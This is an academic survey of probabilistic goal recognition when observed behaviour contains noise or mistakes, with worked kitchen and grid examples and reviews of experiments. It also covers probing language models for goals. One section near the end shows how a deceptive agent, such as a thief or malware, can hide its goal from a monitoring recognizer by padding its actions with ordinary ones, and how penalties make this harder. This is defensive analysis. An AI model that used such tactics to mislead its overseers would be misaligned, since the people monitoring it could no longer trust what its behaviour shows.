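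A policy that is not optimal for any sampled reward gets $G = 0$, so this measure brings back the exact zero. Suppose an agent paces between two squares when it could stay in either, and its reward depends only on its location. It would do better to stay in the square with the higher reward, unless the two rewards are equal. Random rewards are equal with probability zero, so pacing gets a score of 0. If the rewards attach to individual moves instead, pacing can be optimal, and $G$ is small but positive. Xu and Rivera propose counting nearly optimal policies too, since no real agent is perfect. Pacing then gets a positive score even when rewards depend only on location, because it is nearly optimal when the two squares' rewards are close.

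Nobody can compute these probabilities by going through every reward function, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict which of the two methods produced a policy. If it assigns probability $p$ to the policy having come from random rewards, then $G = p/(1-p)$. In tests on 10,000 small random environments, the most useful feature was whether the policy stayed in place. Policies that kept moving and passed through states with more exits were more likely to be optimal for some reward function. But the classifiers could not reliably distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for ordinary random rewards. And when each action led to a random mixture of next states, 10,000 reward functions produced almost 10,000 different optimal policies, which left very little for a classifier to learn.

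They also fine-tuned two versions of a language model, Llama-2-7B. One learned from every word fragment in a text, and the other from only one or ten fragments chosen at random. A classifier could tell from a model's internal activity which training it had received, including on a second set of mathematics problems. The training therefore left a trace, but this doesn't show that the trace is a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ran a similar test on up to 1,000 very small networks, each trained on one of two tasks, and their classifiers did no better than chance at identifying a network's task. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. However, their classifiers used the networks' raw weights rather than their activity, so the two results don't contradict each other.

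### Low scores and missing abilities

A system can also score low because it is bad at the task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticize earlier measures, including those of Orseau and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues, for failing to separate the two. Their own measure compares a system's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

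$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance at full ability} - \text{random performance}}$$

In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could estimate a height when that was its only task, and used the result to calculate how tall a tower it should be able to build. The score is the model's actual improvement over a random tower, divided by the improvement it should be able to achieve. If a random tower averages 15 cm, the model should average 18 cm and it actually averages 17 cm, its score is 2/3. Most of the eight models they tested in early 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only part of the task.

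This measure uses only the goal that the researchers assigned. A model trying to build the lowest tower would score below zero, even though it would have a clear goal. To notice such a goal, the observer has to look for a pattern in the failures.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, may have found such a pattern. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate a grid to a goal square. Some grids contained a key that opened nothing. The model took the best available step about 97% of the time, but 75% of its other steps went towards the key, and it picked the key up in 17% of the runs. Under an ε-greedy model of the agent, the steps towards the key would count as random errors. They may instead reflect a second goal, although Arghal and colleagues do not report how many wrong steps would have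 gone towards that square without a key there.

They also trained classifiers to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. The map was coarse, but the model's actions were broadly consistent with it. Some steps that look like mistakes on the real grid may therefore make sense on the model's map, just as pouring away the first kettleful makes sense to someone who believes the pipe contains lead.

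## How does allowing for noise change the inferred goal?

An agent who seems to be making soup picks up an onion, chops it, picks up a plate and then goes back to cooking. Zhang and colleagues point out that a recognizer that follows the zero-probability convention rejects soup as the goal if no plan for soup includes picking up the plate. Picking up the plate is then an exogenous action, meaning an observed action that no plan for the goal contains. Zhang and colleagues extend their recognizer so that a goal keeps a positive likelihood after such an action.

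The simplest way to achieve this is contamination, a small probability ε that the behaviour comes from a fixed noise distribution $Q$ instead of from a plan:

$$P_\varepsilon(o \mid g) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P(o \mid g) + \varepsilon\,Q(o)$$

The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how to prevent small departures from a method's assumptions from distorting its results. Statisticians have mostly applied it to priors, whereas a recognizer's zero probabilities are in the likelihood. *Likelihood distortion and Bayesian local robustness* (2024) traces the contamination of priors to Berger and Berliner in 1986 and notes that robustness to errors in the likelihood has had much less attention.

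### A limit on what one action can show

Suppose that at each step, with probability 0.05, the agent's choice is replaced by one of the ten kitchen actions selected at random. Every action then has a probability of at least 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 and at most 0.955 under every goal. Observing one action can therefore change the odds between two goals by a factor of at most 0.955/0.005 = 191. With $n$ available actions and noise probability $\varepsilon$, the limit is $1 + n(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$.

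The zero-probability convention has no such limit. One stray action in a thousand can eliminate the true goal, and nothing the agent does later will bring it back. Suppose the observer's list contains tea and soup, with priors of 0.49 each, and caring for the plant, with a prior of 0.02. Every plan for the plant consists of filling the kettle and then watering the plant. The person does both, and then puts a teabag in a mug, which is the next step in every tea plan and in no other plan. Without noise, the watering gives the plant goal a posterior of 1. The teabag then has probability zero under that goal too, and the observer is back at 0/0. With noise at each step, tea falls to 0.11 after the watering but recovers to 0.96 after the teabag. (This assumes that people resume their plan where they left it.)

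Statisticians generally measure this kind of robustness with the posterior influence function, which describes how fast the posterior changes as one shifts a tiny share of the data to a single, arbitrarily extreme point. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) studies methods that replace the negative log likelihood with another loss function, and proves that the influence is bounded if the loss is bounded from below and has a bounded slope. *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (2026) gets a similar limit while also inferring the contamination from the data. These theorems concern tiny changes to a dataset, whereas the factor of 191 limits how far observing one more action can shift the odds. But the problem has a similar cause in both settings, since the negative log likelihood grows without limit as the likelihood approaches zero. With contamination,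 it cannot exceed 5.3 for any one action in the kitchen.

### Noise at one step or throughout

The formula for contamination doesn't specify whether $o$ is one action or the whole trajectory, and the inferred goal depends on which it is.

Suppose first that, with probability 0.05, the whole trajectory is noise. Filling the kettle and then watering the plant has probability 0 under both the plan for tea and the plan for soup, and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 under noise. Allowing for noise, the likelihood is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 for both goals, so with equal priors each has a posterior of 0.5.

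Now suppose noise can enter separately at each step. Filling the kettle has probability 0.95 × 1 + 0.005 = 0.955 if the goal is tea and 0.95 × 0.25 + 0.005 = 0.2425 if it is soup. Watering the plant has probability 0.005 under both goals, so this factor cancels. The posterior probability of tea is 0.955/(0.955 + 0.2425) = 0.80.

| Posterior for tea after | No noise | Whole-trajectory noise | Noise at each step |
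|---|---|---|---|
| The kettle | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The plant | undefined | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| The teabag | undefined | 0.50 | 0.999 |

Two of the rules for continuing after a zero, returning to the prior and keeping the last posterior, now follow from Bayes' rule if the noise is assumed to affect the whole trajectory or each step, respectively. Whole-trajectory noise suits a camera that may have been faulty all along, or a person who may have been pottering about from the start. Noise at each step suits a momentary distraction or a single misread action. An observer who expects slips but models the whole trajectory as noise discards the evidence from the kettle and can't learn anything from the teabag either.

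Whole-trajectory noise also gives a much weaker guarantee. The evidence can change the odds by a factor of up to 1,901 for two actions, but up to 1.9 billion for eight, because any particular sequence of eight random actions is very improbable. If a tea-maker makes one slip and the resulting sequence matches a plan for another goal, the observer may be almost as wrong as without any allowance for noise.

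After the watering, an observer that uses whole-trajectory noise is certain that the behaviour is random, since no plan produces it. When wandering was a separate hypothesis, the same conclusion appeared as a posterior of 1 for wandering. Here the random trajectories count as tea or soup, so the observer reports 0.5 for each, as it would if it had seen nothing, which makes the even split easy to misread.

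With noise at each step, the size of ε hardly affects this example. Even if half of all actions were random (ε = 0.5), the posterior probability of tea after the watering would be 0.76. But ε does affect how much the observer can learn from later actions. One action can change the odds by a factor of at most 11 when ε = 0.5, and at most 9,991 when ε = 0.001.

### When the noise depends on the goal

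The watering cancelled out because $Q$ was the same for both goals. But tea-makers may be more likely than soup-makers to water the plant, as in the earlier fallback theory of interruptions. If, when departing from the plan, tea-makers water the plant three times in ten and soup-makers one time in ten, the posterior for tea rises to 0.92. If the rates are swapped, it falls to 0.57. Different values of ε for the two goals would also shift the posterior.

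Making ε smaller doesn't help, because only the ratio of the action's probabilities under the two goals matters. The same is true of any small numbers that replace the zeros. If $Q$ assigns zero probability to the watering under one goal but not the other, a single action can again eliminate a goal. Using the same $Q$ for every goal avoids both problems, but it assumes that distractions carry no information about the goal.

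### More confident with every lap

With equal noise at each step, the posterior for tea would stay at 0.80 even if the person watered the plant twenty times, though one might expect the observer to become less sure. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, give a cooking example in which the candidate goals are fried eggs, boiled potatoes and chicken soup, and the person heats the oven, which is useless for all three. They argue that a recognizer should become less confident as such behaviour accumulates, until it treats all the goals as equally probable. Under Ramírez and Geffner's formula, the recognizer instead becomes more confident.

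In their test, an agent on an 11-by-11 grid sets off along a shortest route to goal 1. At a certain square it starts walking in circles, returning to the same square each time. These are the probabilities of goal 1, including those from a corrected formula that Masters and Sardina propose:

| Visit to the square | Ramírez–Geffner, β = 1 | Ramírez–Geffner, β = 0.1 | Self-modulating formula |
|---|---|---|---|
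| First | 0.9693 | 0.4200 | 0.9842 |
| Second | 0.9842 | 0.4656 | 0.5752 |
| Third | 0.9842 | 0.4789 | 0.4295 |
| Tenth | 0.9842 | 0.4820 | 0.3383 |

The cause is the 1 in the likelihood $1/(1+e^{\beta\Delta})$, where Δ is the extra cost of the observed behaviour. Masters and Sardina proved in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* that once a path is wasteful, Δ is its extra length over the shortest route. On the first visit, the published probabilities correspond to a Δ of 0 for goal 1, about 4.1 for goal 2 and about 8.8 for goal 3. With β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.5, 0.016 and 0.00015, so goal 1 is 32 times as probable as goal 2.

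Suppose the agent walks a loop that costs 4. This adds 4 to every Δ, and the first two likelihoods fall to 0.018 and 0.00029. Goal 1 is now 62 times as probable as goal 2. Goal 1 gains because the 1 in the denominator had halved its likelihood and hardly changed the others, but no longer matters once $e^{\beta\Delta}$ is large for every goal. Masters and Sardina prove that the most probable goal gains probability in this way whenever wasteful behaviour adds the same cost to every goal.

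The gain is small, since the odds can at most double if Δ starts at 0 for the leading goal. But the likelihood of goal 1 fell by a factor of 28 while its posterior rose, and an observer who looks only at the posterior would miss that fall. The inferred probabilities also change sharply when the agent zigzags. With β = 1, the formula gives goal 3 a probability of 0.98 at one point and goal 1 over 0.99 a few steps later.

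Dropping the 1, so that the likelihood is proportional to $e^{-\beta\Delta}$, removes the anomaly but not the overconfidence. The cost of a loop then cancels exactly, and goal 1 stays at 0.9842 however often the agent goes round. Masters and Sardina therefore also reduce β when the behaviour looks wasteful. They measure this with the rationality measure

$$\text{RM} = \max_g \frac{c(g)}{c(g,o)}$$

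where $c(g)$ is the cost of the cheapest plan for $g$ and $c(g,o)$ is the cost of the cheapest plan that contains the observations. It equals 1 if the behaviour is optimal for at least one goal. The ratio comes from a rival recognizer by Vered, Kaminka and Biham, who used it to score the goals themselves. That has its own fault, because when an agent wastes enough effort, the most distant goal comes out on top.

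The self-modulating formula is then

$$P(g \mid o) \propto P(g)\,e^{-\beta\Delta}, \qquad \beta = \text{RM}^{\gamma}$$

where γ sets how quickly confidence drops. If the shortest route to a goal costs 10 and the cheapest one containing the observed loop costs 20, RM is 0.5, so with γ = 2, β is 0.25. The last column of the table uses γ = 2. By the tenth visit, the three goals are almost equally probable. On the zigzag path, the gap between the most and least probable goals ends at 0.07, compared with 0.58 under the original formula with β = 1. The order of the goals is the same under both formulas.

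This does what Masters and Sardina wanted, but β comes from a rule they chose, not from a probability model, and somebody has to pick γ. RM also cannot rise again, because the cost of a loop remains part of every later plan. After the second visit, β is 0.16. If the agent then walks straight towards goal 1 until the gap in Δ between goals 1 and 2 reaches 10, the odds of goal 1 over goal 2 are only about 5 to 1, compared with 22,000 to 1 with β = 1. Masters and Sardina leave the problem of restoring confidence in an agent who is back on track to future work.

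### Inferring β from the behaviour

An observer can also treat β as unknown and infer it together with the goal. If no goal explains the behaviour well at a high β, probability shifts towards low values of β, under which the behaviour is weak evidence about the goal.

Suppose an agent chooses one of four moves at each step. For each of two goals, A and B, one move is best and the other three cost 1 more. The observer initially considers A and B equally likely, and likewise β = 0 and β = 3.

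| Behaviour so far | Probability of A, β fixed at 3 | Probability of A, β inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two moves towards A | 0.998 | 0.93 |
| Then three moves that suit neither goal | 0.998 | 0.52 |
| Then four more moves towards A | above 0.999 | 0.91 |

After three useless moves, β = 0 explains the behaviour far better than β = 3, so the posterior over goals is almost flat. Four good moves then make β = 3 credible again and restore most of the lost confidence, which the self-modulating formula cannot restore.

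With β = 0, every move is equally probable whatever the goal is, so giving β = 0 some prior probability is the same as contaminating the whole trajectory with uniform noise. It pulls the posterior back towards the prior for the same reason. If the observer instead allows β to change between steps, the model becomes more like one with noise at each step. In the extreme case, where β is drawn afresh for every move, the three useless moves cancel out and the probability of A stays at 0.94.

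Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) used this method in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* to keep a small drone away from a person walking through a room. They interpret β as the robot's confidence in its model of the person, not as how rational the person is. Someone who steps round a coffee spill is acting rationally, but looks irrational to a robot that cannot see the spill. The robot keeps probabilities for about ten values of β and moves them back towards equality between observations, so that older behaviour counts for less. The method in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) similarly mixes a share of the initial belief back in at every step.

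Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to three versions of a simulated drone. One version inferred β, and the other two fixed it at 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three versions were about equally safe and efficient. When people had to avoid a spill that the drone didn't know about, the version that inferred β kept further away from them and reached its destination sooner. When people walked to a goal missing from the drone's list, all three versions kept a similar distance from them, but the one that inferred β was several seconds faster. The fixed values were extreme, so the tests don't show how much of this advantage would remain against a well-chosen value in between. Because the walks were recordings, the people couldn't react to the drone.

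Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, applied the idea to inferring what a person wants a robot to do. Twelve people guided a robot arm that carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's candidate goals were different weightings of three aims: moving efficiently, keeping the cup near the table and keeping it away from a laptop. When people avoided the laptop, the posterior put a high probability on the right goal and a high β for 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, an aim that wasn't on the list, the posterior was nearly even across the goals and concentrated on the lowest values of β. If all the probability falls on β = 0, the posterior over goals equals the prior, so the demonstration has no effect on the inferred goal.

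A poor fit is only a partial test for a missing goal, though. From another starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident of the wrong goal. The robot made the opposite error when people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The mathematically best path goes straight down to the table and stays there, but most people lowered the arm gradually. From one such demonstration, the robot could not clearly identify the goal, although it was on the list. It could when it combined all twelve demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of how people make mistakes. They also note that the problem grows with the number of goals the robot considers, since one of them is then likely to fit any single demonstration.

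In a further study, another 12 people corrected the arm's behaviour by pushing it while it moved. An approximate version of the method learned significantly better than one with fixed β when the correction concerned something outside the robot's list, but the difference was not significant for things on the list.

### What doubt costs

A low β guards against bad inferences but also weakens good ones. In the example with four moves, each step towards A multiplies the odds in its favour by $e^\beta$. To reach a probability of 0.95 from an even start, the observer needs one step with β = 3, three with β = 1 and 30 with β = 0.1. The agent in Masters and Sardina's test had taken a perfectly efficient route to goal 1 before it began to loop. For that route, the recognizer gave goal 1 a probability of 0.97 with β = 1 but only 0.42 with β = 0.1, which is too low for a kitchen robot that waits for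 0.75 before acting.

Robots that help people operate a machine often depend on this kind of confidence. *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) describes one that commits to a goal only once that goal's posterior probability passes a threshold. The paper proposes arranging the objects on a table so that the person's movements distinguish the goals sooner, without assuming the person is more efficient. In the four-move example, doubling the penalty for a wrong move would reduce the 30 steps to 15.

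*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes a controller that adjusts the robot's autonomy continuously instead of using a fixed threshold. The adjustment depends on the entropy of the posterior, which measures how evenly the probability is spread across the goals, divided by its largest possible value. The result is 0 when the robot is certain of one goal and 1 when all goals are equally probable. For the efficient route to goal 1, it would be 0.13 with β = 1 and 0.98 with β = 0.1. A designer who chose β = 0.1 would therefore make the robot treat an efficient person as almost completely unpredictable.

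### Habits are not noise

A single β also treats every departure from the best plan as random. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, object that people depart from it in regular ways, and that these regularities can reveal their goal. In their example, a person leaves home for either a grocery shop to the northeast or a workplace to the southeast. Two routes to the shop take equally long, but the person always takes the northern one because it passes through a park. If this person sets off east, a recognizer that uses only distances assigns both destinations about the same probability, while one that accounts for the habit infers the workplace. Lowering β would only make the first recognizer's inferences less certain.

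GRAIL learns from examples how the agent behaves under each goal, including its habits and inefficiencies. In one test, the agent made unnecessary turns before every action on a small grid. With six candidate goals and 30% of the trajectory visible, the simplest version of GRAIL had an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 means no errors, compared with 0.57 for a recognizer that had learned efficient behaviour. With two goals and 10% visible, it scored slightly lower than that recognizer, at 0.80 compared with 0.83. The unnecessary turns followed the same pattern in the examples and in the test, which suits a method that learns patterns. GRAIL needs examples for every goal, so it cannot account for a distraction that nobody has recorded.

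*More Than Irrational* (2025) presents a method for inferring which cognitive limit an agent has as the agent acts. In simulations, the error in the estimated limit fell by 90% within 45 steps. However, the simulated agents came from the same model that the method used for inference, so this result shows that the method can find a limit of a kind already included in its model.

The observer can also vary β from one observation to the next. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) does this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. It sets a lower β for judgments expected to be less reliable, so that they count for less, whereas a fixed β implies that people's errors are equally likely everywhere. An observer who knows that people fill the time while a kettle boils could similarly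 use a low β for those minutes and a high one for the rest. The watering would then be weak evidence about the goal, while the kettle and the teabag would keep their full weight.

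## What happens when unexplained observations are discarded at a cost?

An observer who sees somebody fill a kettle and water a plant could ignore the plant and judge by the kettle alone. Ignoring evidence has to cost something, though, because otherwise every goal could fit any behaviour by ignoring all of it. Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea (2016), in *Plan Recognition as Planning Revisited*, set a price. Their recognizer goes through the observations in order. It either explains an observation, by finding it in the plan, or discards it and adds a penalty to the plan's score:

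$$V(\pi) = \text{cost}(\pi) + b_1 M(\pi) + b_2 N(\pi)$$

Here $N$ is the number of discarded observations, which they call noisy, and $M$ is the number of missing observations, which the plan should have produced but the observer did not see. A lower score is better. In their experiments $b_1$ was 2 and $b_2$ was 4, so discarding an observation added as much to the score as four actions of cost 1. "Explain" and "discard" are extra actions with their own costs, so a planner can search for low-scoring plans.

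### A grid where one observation excludes a goal

In their example, an agent on a grid is heading for A or B, and the observer has three observations of its path. The agent cannot return to a cell, enter the grey cells or move diagonally up and to the left. Under these rules, no path to B contains all three observations, so Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method gives B a probability of 0 and A a probability of 1. But the third observation may be a mistake, in which case the agent could be heading for B.

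Sohrabi and colleagues let B discard the third observation. They report only that B then has a positive probability, smaller than A's, so the following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the best path to A has five moves, three of them observed, so two observations are missing and the score is 5 + 2 × 2 = 9. The best path to B has seven moves. It explains two observations, leaves five missing and discards one, so its score is 7 + 2 × 5 + 4 = 21. Sohrabi and colleagues then give each plan in their sample the weight

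$$w(\pi) = 1 - \beta_0\,\frac{V(\pi)}{\sum_{\pi'} V(\pi')}$$

where $\beta_0$ is a constant, and normalize. With $\beta_0$ = 1 and one plan per goal, A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.3.

### Two stray observations

To test the method, Sohrabi and colleagues took plans for listed goals in four domains and added two random observations to each problem, about 12% of the total. They sampled plans in two ways. The top-k version searches for the 1,000 plans with the lowest scores, and the diverse version searches for 50 plans that differ from one another. The table shows how often the true goal was among those ranked most likely. Each range covers four levels of observation, from a quarter of the plan to all of it.

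| Domain | Ramírez–Geffner (2010) | Top-k plans | Diverse plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen (3 goals) | 0–14% | 14–57% | 43–86% |
| Grid (5 goals) | 0–5% | 14–43% | 19–48% |
| Intrusion (20 goals) | 23–30% | 2–17% | 26–51% |
| Campus (2 goals) | 81–100% | 58–95% | 53–58% |

The older method did worse in Kitchen than guessing, which would be right a third of the time, but it rarely singled out a wrong goal. On average, between 2.4 and 3.0 of the three goals tied for most likely, and the true goal's average probability was between 0 and 0.14. When the planner found no plan containing the observations for a given goal, Sohrabi and colleagues assigned that goal a high cost, which pushed its probability almost to zero. With all the goals near zero, the method could not rank them, as in the kitchen observer's 0/0 case, and the scoring evidently gave no credit for such ties.

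The diverse version clearly improves on that, but the evidence is limited. Every percentage for Kitchen is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that each level of observation had only seven problems. In Campus, the diverse version was barely better than a coin toss, and the older method did far better.

The top-k version did worse than the older method in Intrusion mainly because its planner ran out of time. It was already worse there without stray observations, at 2–25% compared with the older method's 40%. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) reports that a reimplementation of the top-k version timed out on every noisy problem, even with 20 minutes for each.

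### What the penalties do

Sohrabi and colleagues also tried other values of $b_1$ and $b_2$ and found no significant difference, possibly because a plan's weight changes little with its score. In a sample of 50 plans with $\beta_0 = 1$, a plan with an average score has a weight of 1 − 1/50 = 0.98, and a plan with twice the average score has a weight of 0.96. A goal's probability therefore depends mostly on how many of the sampled plans achieve it. The penalties still help to decide which plans enter the top-k sample, but they have less influence on a sample chosen for diversity.

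With fewer plans, the penalties can determine which goal is most probable. Suppose the person in the kitchen has filled the kettle and watered the plant, and the candidate goals are tea and a glass of water. The tea plan has four actions. It explains the kettle, discards the watering and has three missing observations, so its score is 4 + 2 × 3 + 4 = 14. The plan for a glass of water has one action, filling a glass. It discards both observations and has one missing observation, so its score is 1 + 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11. With one plan for each goal, the glass of water gets a probability of 0.56, although nothing the person has done suggests it.

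Tea loses because its plan is longer and the person hasn't finished it. The score includes the plan's full cost and counts every step that hasn't happened yet as a missing observation. Tea would win if $b_2$ were above 7, or if $b_1$ were 0 and $b_2$ were above 3. A low penalty for discarding evidence therefore favours easy goals that explain little. In the tests, the observations came from complete plans, so steps that hadn't happened yet were not a problem.

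It is safer to score each goal only by the extra cost that the observations impose on it, as Ramírez and Geffner do. The extra cost is then 4 for tea, which requires discarding the watering, and 8 for the glass of water, which requires discarding both actions. Tea ranks higher for any positive penalty per discarded action. If the likelihood also falls exponentially with this extra cost, a penalty of 4 works much like contamination at each step in which the stray action has a probability of $e^{-4}$, or about 0.02.

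### An allowance instead of a price

Meneguzzi and colleagues allow a fixed share of the observations to be ignored for each goal without penalty, then compare how much the rest add to the cost of each goal's plan. In their example, seven of eight observations come from a plan for goal 1 and the eighth is spurious. A plan for either goal would cost 3 without the observations. If the plan has to include all eight, the estimated costs are 13 for goal 1 and 11 for goal 2, so the recognizer picks goal 2. With an allowance of 20%, one observation can be ignored for each goal. The estimated costs fall to 7 for goal 1 and 9 for goal 2, so the recognizer picks goal 1.

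For each goal, the method ignores whichever observation fits that goal worst, so it may treat different observations as noise for different goals. The allowance for noise is also the same whether or not all the observations fit the goal, so the method relies on knowing the error rate. In the tests the allowance was 20%, the rate at which the researchers had added random observations.

Rounding makes even this allowance too small for short sequences. When 10% of the plan is visible, a typical problem has between one and three real observations, and the benchmark adds one stray observation. Twenty per cent of two to four observations rounds down to zero, so the recognizer can't ignore any of them. Across all levels of observation, the better version's agreement with the reference answers fell from 0.80 without noise to 0.68 with it, where 1 means the two sets of goals are identical.

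Amado, Pereira and Meneguzzi (2023), in *Robust Neuro-Symbolic Goal and Plan Recognition*, use past behaviour to decide which observations to discard. Their program predicts the agent's next states using a neural network trained on earlier plans and an estimate of the distance to the goal. If it can get from the states before an observation to those after it without passing through that observation, it treats the observation as noise. It then prefers the goals whose predicted states match the most observations, so a goal cannot rank first just because every observation that conflicts with it was discarded.

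In a block-stacking domain, replacing 10% of the observations with wrong ones cut the precision of Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method (the share of the goals it returned that were correct) from 0.40 to 0.11, and replacing 20% cut it to 0.07. The new method's precision fell from 0.95 to 0.92 and 0.91. In a logistics domain, the same noise hardly hurt the older method, whose precision was 0.44 without noise, 0.53 with 10% noise and 0.40 with 20%. The new method also needs examples of earlier plans in the same domain.

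### Inserting the action into the plan

Zhang and colleagues keep the unexpected action instead of discarding it, using a technique called task insertion. When their soup-maker picks up a plate, they add that exogenous action to the soup plan. Their model first breaks the goal down into actions, favouring lower-cost breakdowns. The agent then chooses at random among the actions it can take next, including any inserted action.

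Suppose soup takes three actions in a fixed order: picking up the onion, chopping it and cooking. The agent then has one option at each step. If picking up a plate is added to the list as a distraction, the agent has two equally likely options at each step until it picks up the plate. The probability of onion, chopping, plate, cooking is therefore ½ × ½ × ½ × 1 = 1/8. The observer doesn't know how much of the plan the agent has carried out, and in their experiments Zhang and colleagues treat every stopping point as equally likely. The longer plan has five possible stopping points instead of four, so picking up the plate after chopping the onion reduces the likelihood of soup by a factor of 8 × 5/4 = 10. If the agent had picked up the plate first, the factor would be only 2.5. It is hard to see why a later distraction should count more against soup. The model also takes the list of inserted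 actions as given, so an unusual distraction reduces the likelihood no more than a common one.

A goal still has a positive posterior exactly when some plan for it contains the observations, but the plan may now include inserted actions, so many more goals qualify. Zhang and colleagues prove that the same condition applies to their approximate method if its planner never returns a wrong plan and always finds a plan when one exists. They also prove that each additional observation lowers a goal's likelihood, though the goal's posterior also depends on how much the observation lowers the likelihoods of the other goals.

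Insertion doesn't remove every zero probability, because the agent must still be able to carry out the whole plan. If the person in the kitchen has blown the only fuse, the likelihood of tea is still zero. A recognizer that discards the observation keeps tea as a possible goal by planning as if the fuse had never blown. It could then correctly infer that the person wants tea but wrongly predict that the kettle will boil.

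The main experiments contained no exogenous actions. They used a cooking domain with more than 1,000 possible combinations of dishes and compared the new recognizer with that of Höller and colleagues, which accepts or rejects goals without giving probabilities. This is how often each recognizer's first choice was correct when it saw every action up to a given point:

| Share of the plan seen | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
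|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 10.5% | 44.0% | 75.5% | 80.3% |
| Höller and colleagues | 6.0% | 32.6% | 80.9% | 91.5% |

The new recognizer is more accurate than the older one early on but less accurate later. Zhang and colleagues attribute the later result to the test data, which came from planners that minimize cost, whereas their model doesn't assume that agents always choose the cheapest plan. A simplified version based only on plan costs was correct 91.3% of the time at the 80% level, almost the same as the older recognizer. When they deleted a fifth of the observations, the early advantage nearly disappeared (4.9% compared with 4.0% at the first level, and 21.8% compared with 22.0% at the second).

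Zhang and colleagues had no planner that supports task insertion, so they could analyse exogenous actions but not test their new method on them. They checked how the older recognizer handles such actions, using a single recipe for spaghetti carbonara. When they added milk to a second pot, the recognizer inferred that the cook was also making vanilla pudding. When they added spaghetti to a third pot instead, it found no plan and returned nothing. The check confirms that strict matching is fragile, but it doesn't show whether the new method would rank carbonara first.

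### Hiding a goal among ordinary actions

Sohrabi and colleagues mention malware that deliberately obscures its activity as one source of unreliable observations. Such an agent can take advantage of a recognizer that discards evidence. (Planning to hide a goal from an observer is an established research topic, which *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) reviews.)

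Suppose a security system considers two goals, delivering parcels and stealing from a storeroom. A thief tries the locked storeroom door, which no delivery plan includes, and then carries out four actions that belong to a delivery. An allowance of 20% lets the system discard one of the five observations when it evaluates each goal. For delivery, it discards the attempt on the door, which leaves no extra cost. For theft, it can discard one delivery action but must include the other three as detours, at a cost of 1 each. If the likelihood falls exponentially with the extra cost and β is 1, delivery is about 20 times as probable as theft, and the attempt on the door, the only revealing action, has no effect on the result.

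If each discarded observation carries a penalty, the thief needs more actions to deceive the system. With a penalty of 4, the delivery goal receives a penalty of 4 for the door and the theft goal receives 1 for each delivery action, so the thief needs five delivery actions to make delivery the more probable goal. Strict matching would permanently rule out delivery as soon as the thief tried the door, but it has a worse weakness. If the system uses a plan library, the thief can rule out theft with one action that no theft plan contains, such as watering a plant.

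The penalty should therefore depend on the action. If one honest courier in 10,000 tries the storeroom door by mistake, the matching penalty is ln 10,000, or 9.2, and the thief needs ten delivery actions instead of five. Setting these penalties requires data on honest mistakes and on how often thieves deliver parcels.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Most of these tests take a plan for a listed goal, delete some of its actions and perhaps add random ones. Any stray observations are therefore unrelated to the agent's goal, and the rest of the behaviour still points to a goal on the list. This is a reasonable test for faulty sensors, but it doesn't show what a recognizer would do with a person who has an unlisted goal, gives up halfway or deliberately misleads the observer.

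The proportion of noise also varies, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show this. *An LP-Based Approach for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) extended the noisy dataset to more domains by adding two stray actions at every level of observation. In one of these domains, a problem with a quarter of the plan visible has 4.4 observations on average, so nearly half are noise. When the whole plan is visible, the two stray actions are a small fraction of the observations.

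Researchers sometimes choose noise that their recognizers can explain. In *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent takes two steps away from its path and then returns, so a plan for the true goal can still contain everything it did. The reason given in the paper is that most planning-based recognizers would treat observations of random actions that don't fit together as an impossible plan. Sohrabi and colleagues did the opposite in the Kitchen domain. The original rules allowed a plan to include taking an object it didn't need, so they changed the rules to make the stray observations impossible to explain. Without that change, the domain would have been a much weaker test of discarding observations.

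Even the plans for listed goals cover only part of what an agent might do. In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) point out that the planners that generated the existing datasets all use heuristic search, which favours certain plans. They generated five plans for the same arrangement of lettered blocks and deleted half the actions from each. A leading recognizer identified the goal from only one of the five.

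They then built a dataset with five plans per goal and counted a goal as recognized if the recognizer succeeded on a set share of the five. With half of each plan visible, precision was 90% when one success was enough and 54% when all five were required. With 10% visible, the corresponding figures were 57% and 13%. A recognizer may therefore do well on the usual benchmarks partly because it suits the planner that produced them. But this dataset also assumes that the true goal is on the list of candidate goals, so it tests unfamiliar ways of pursuing a known goal.

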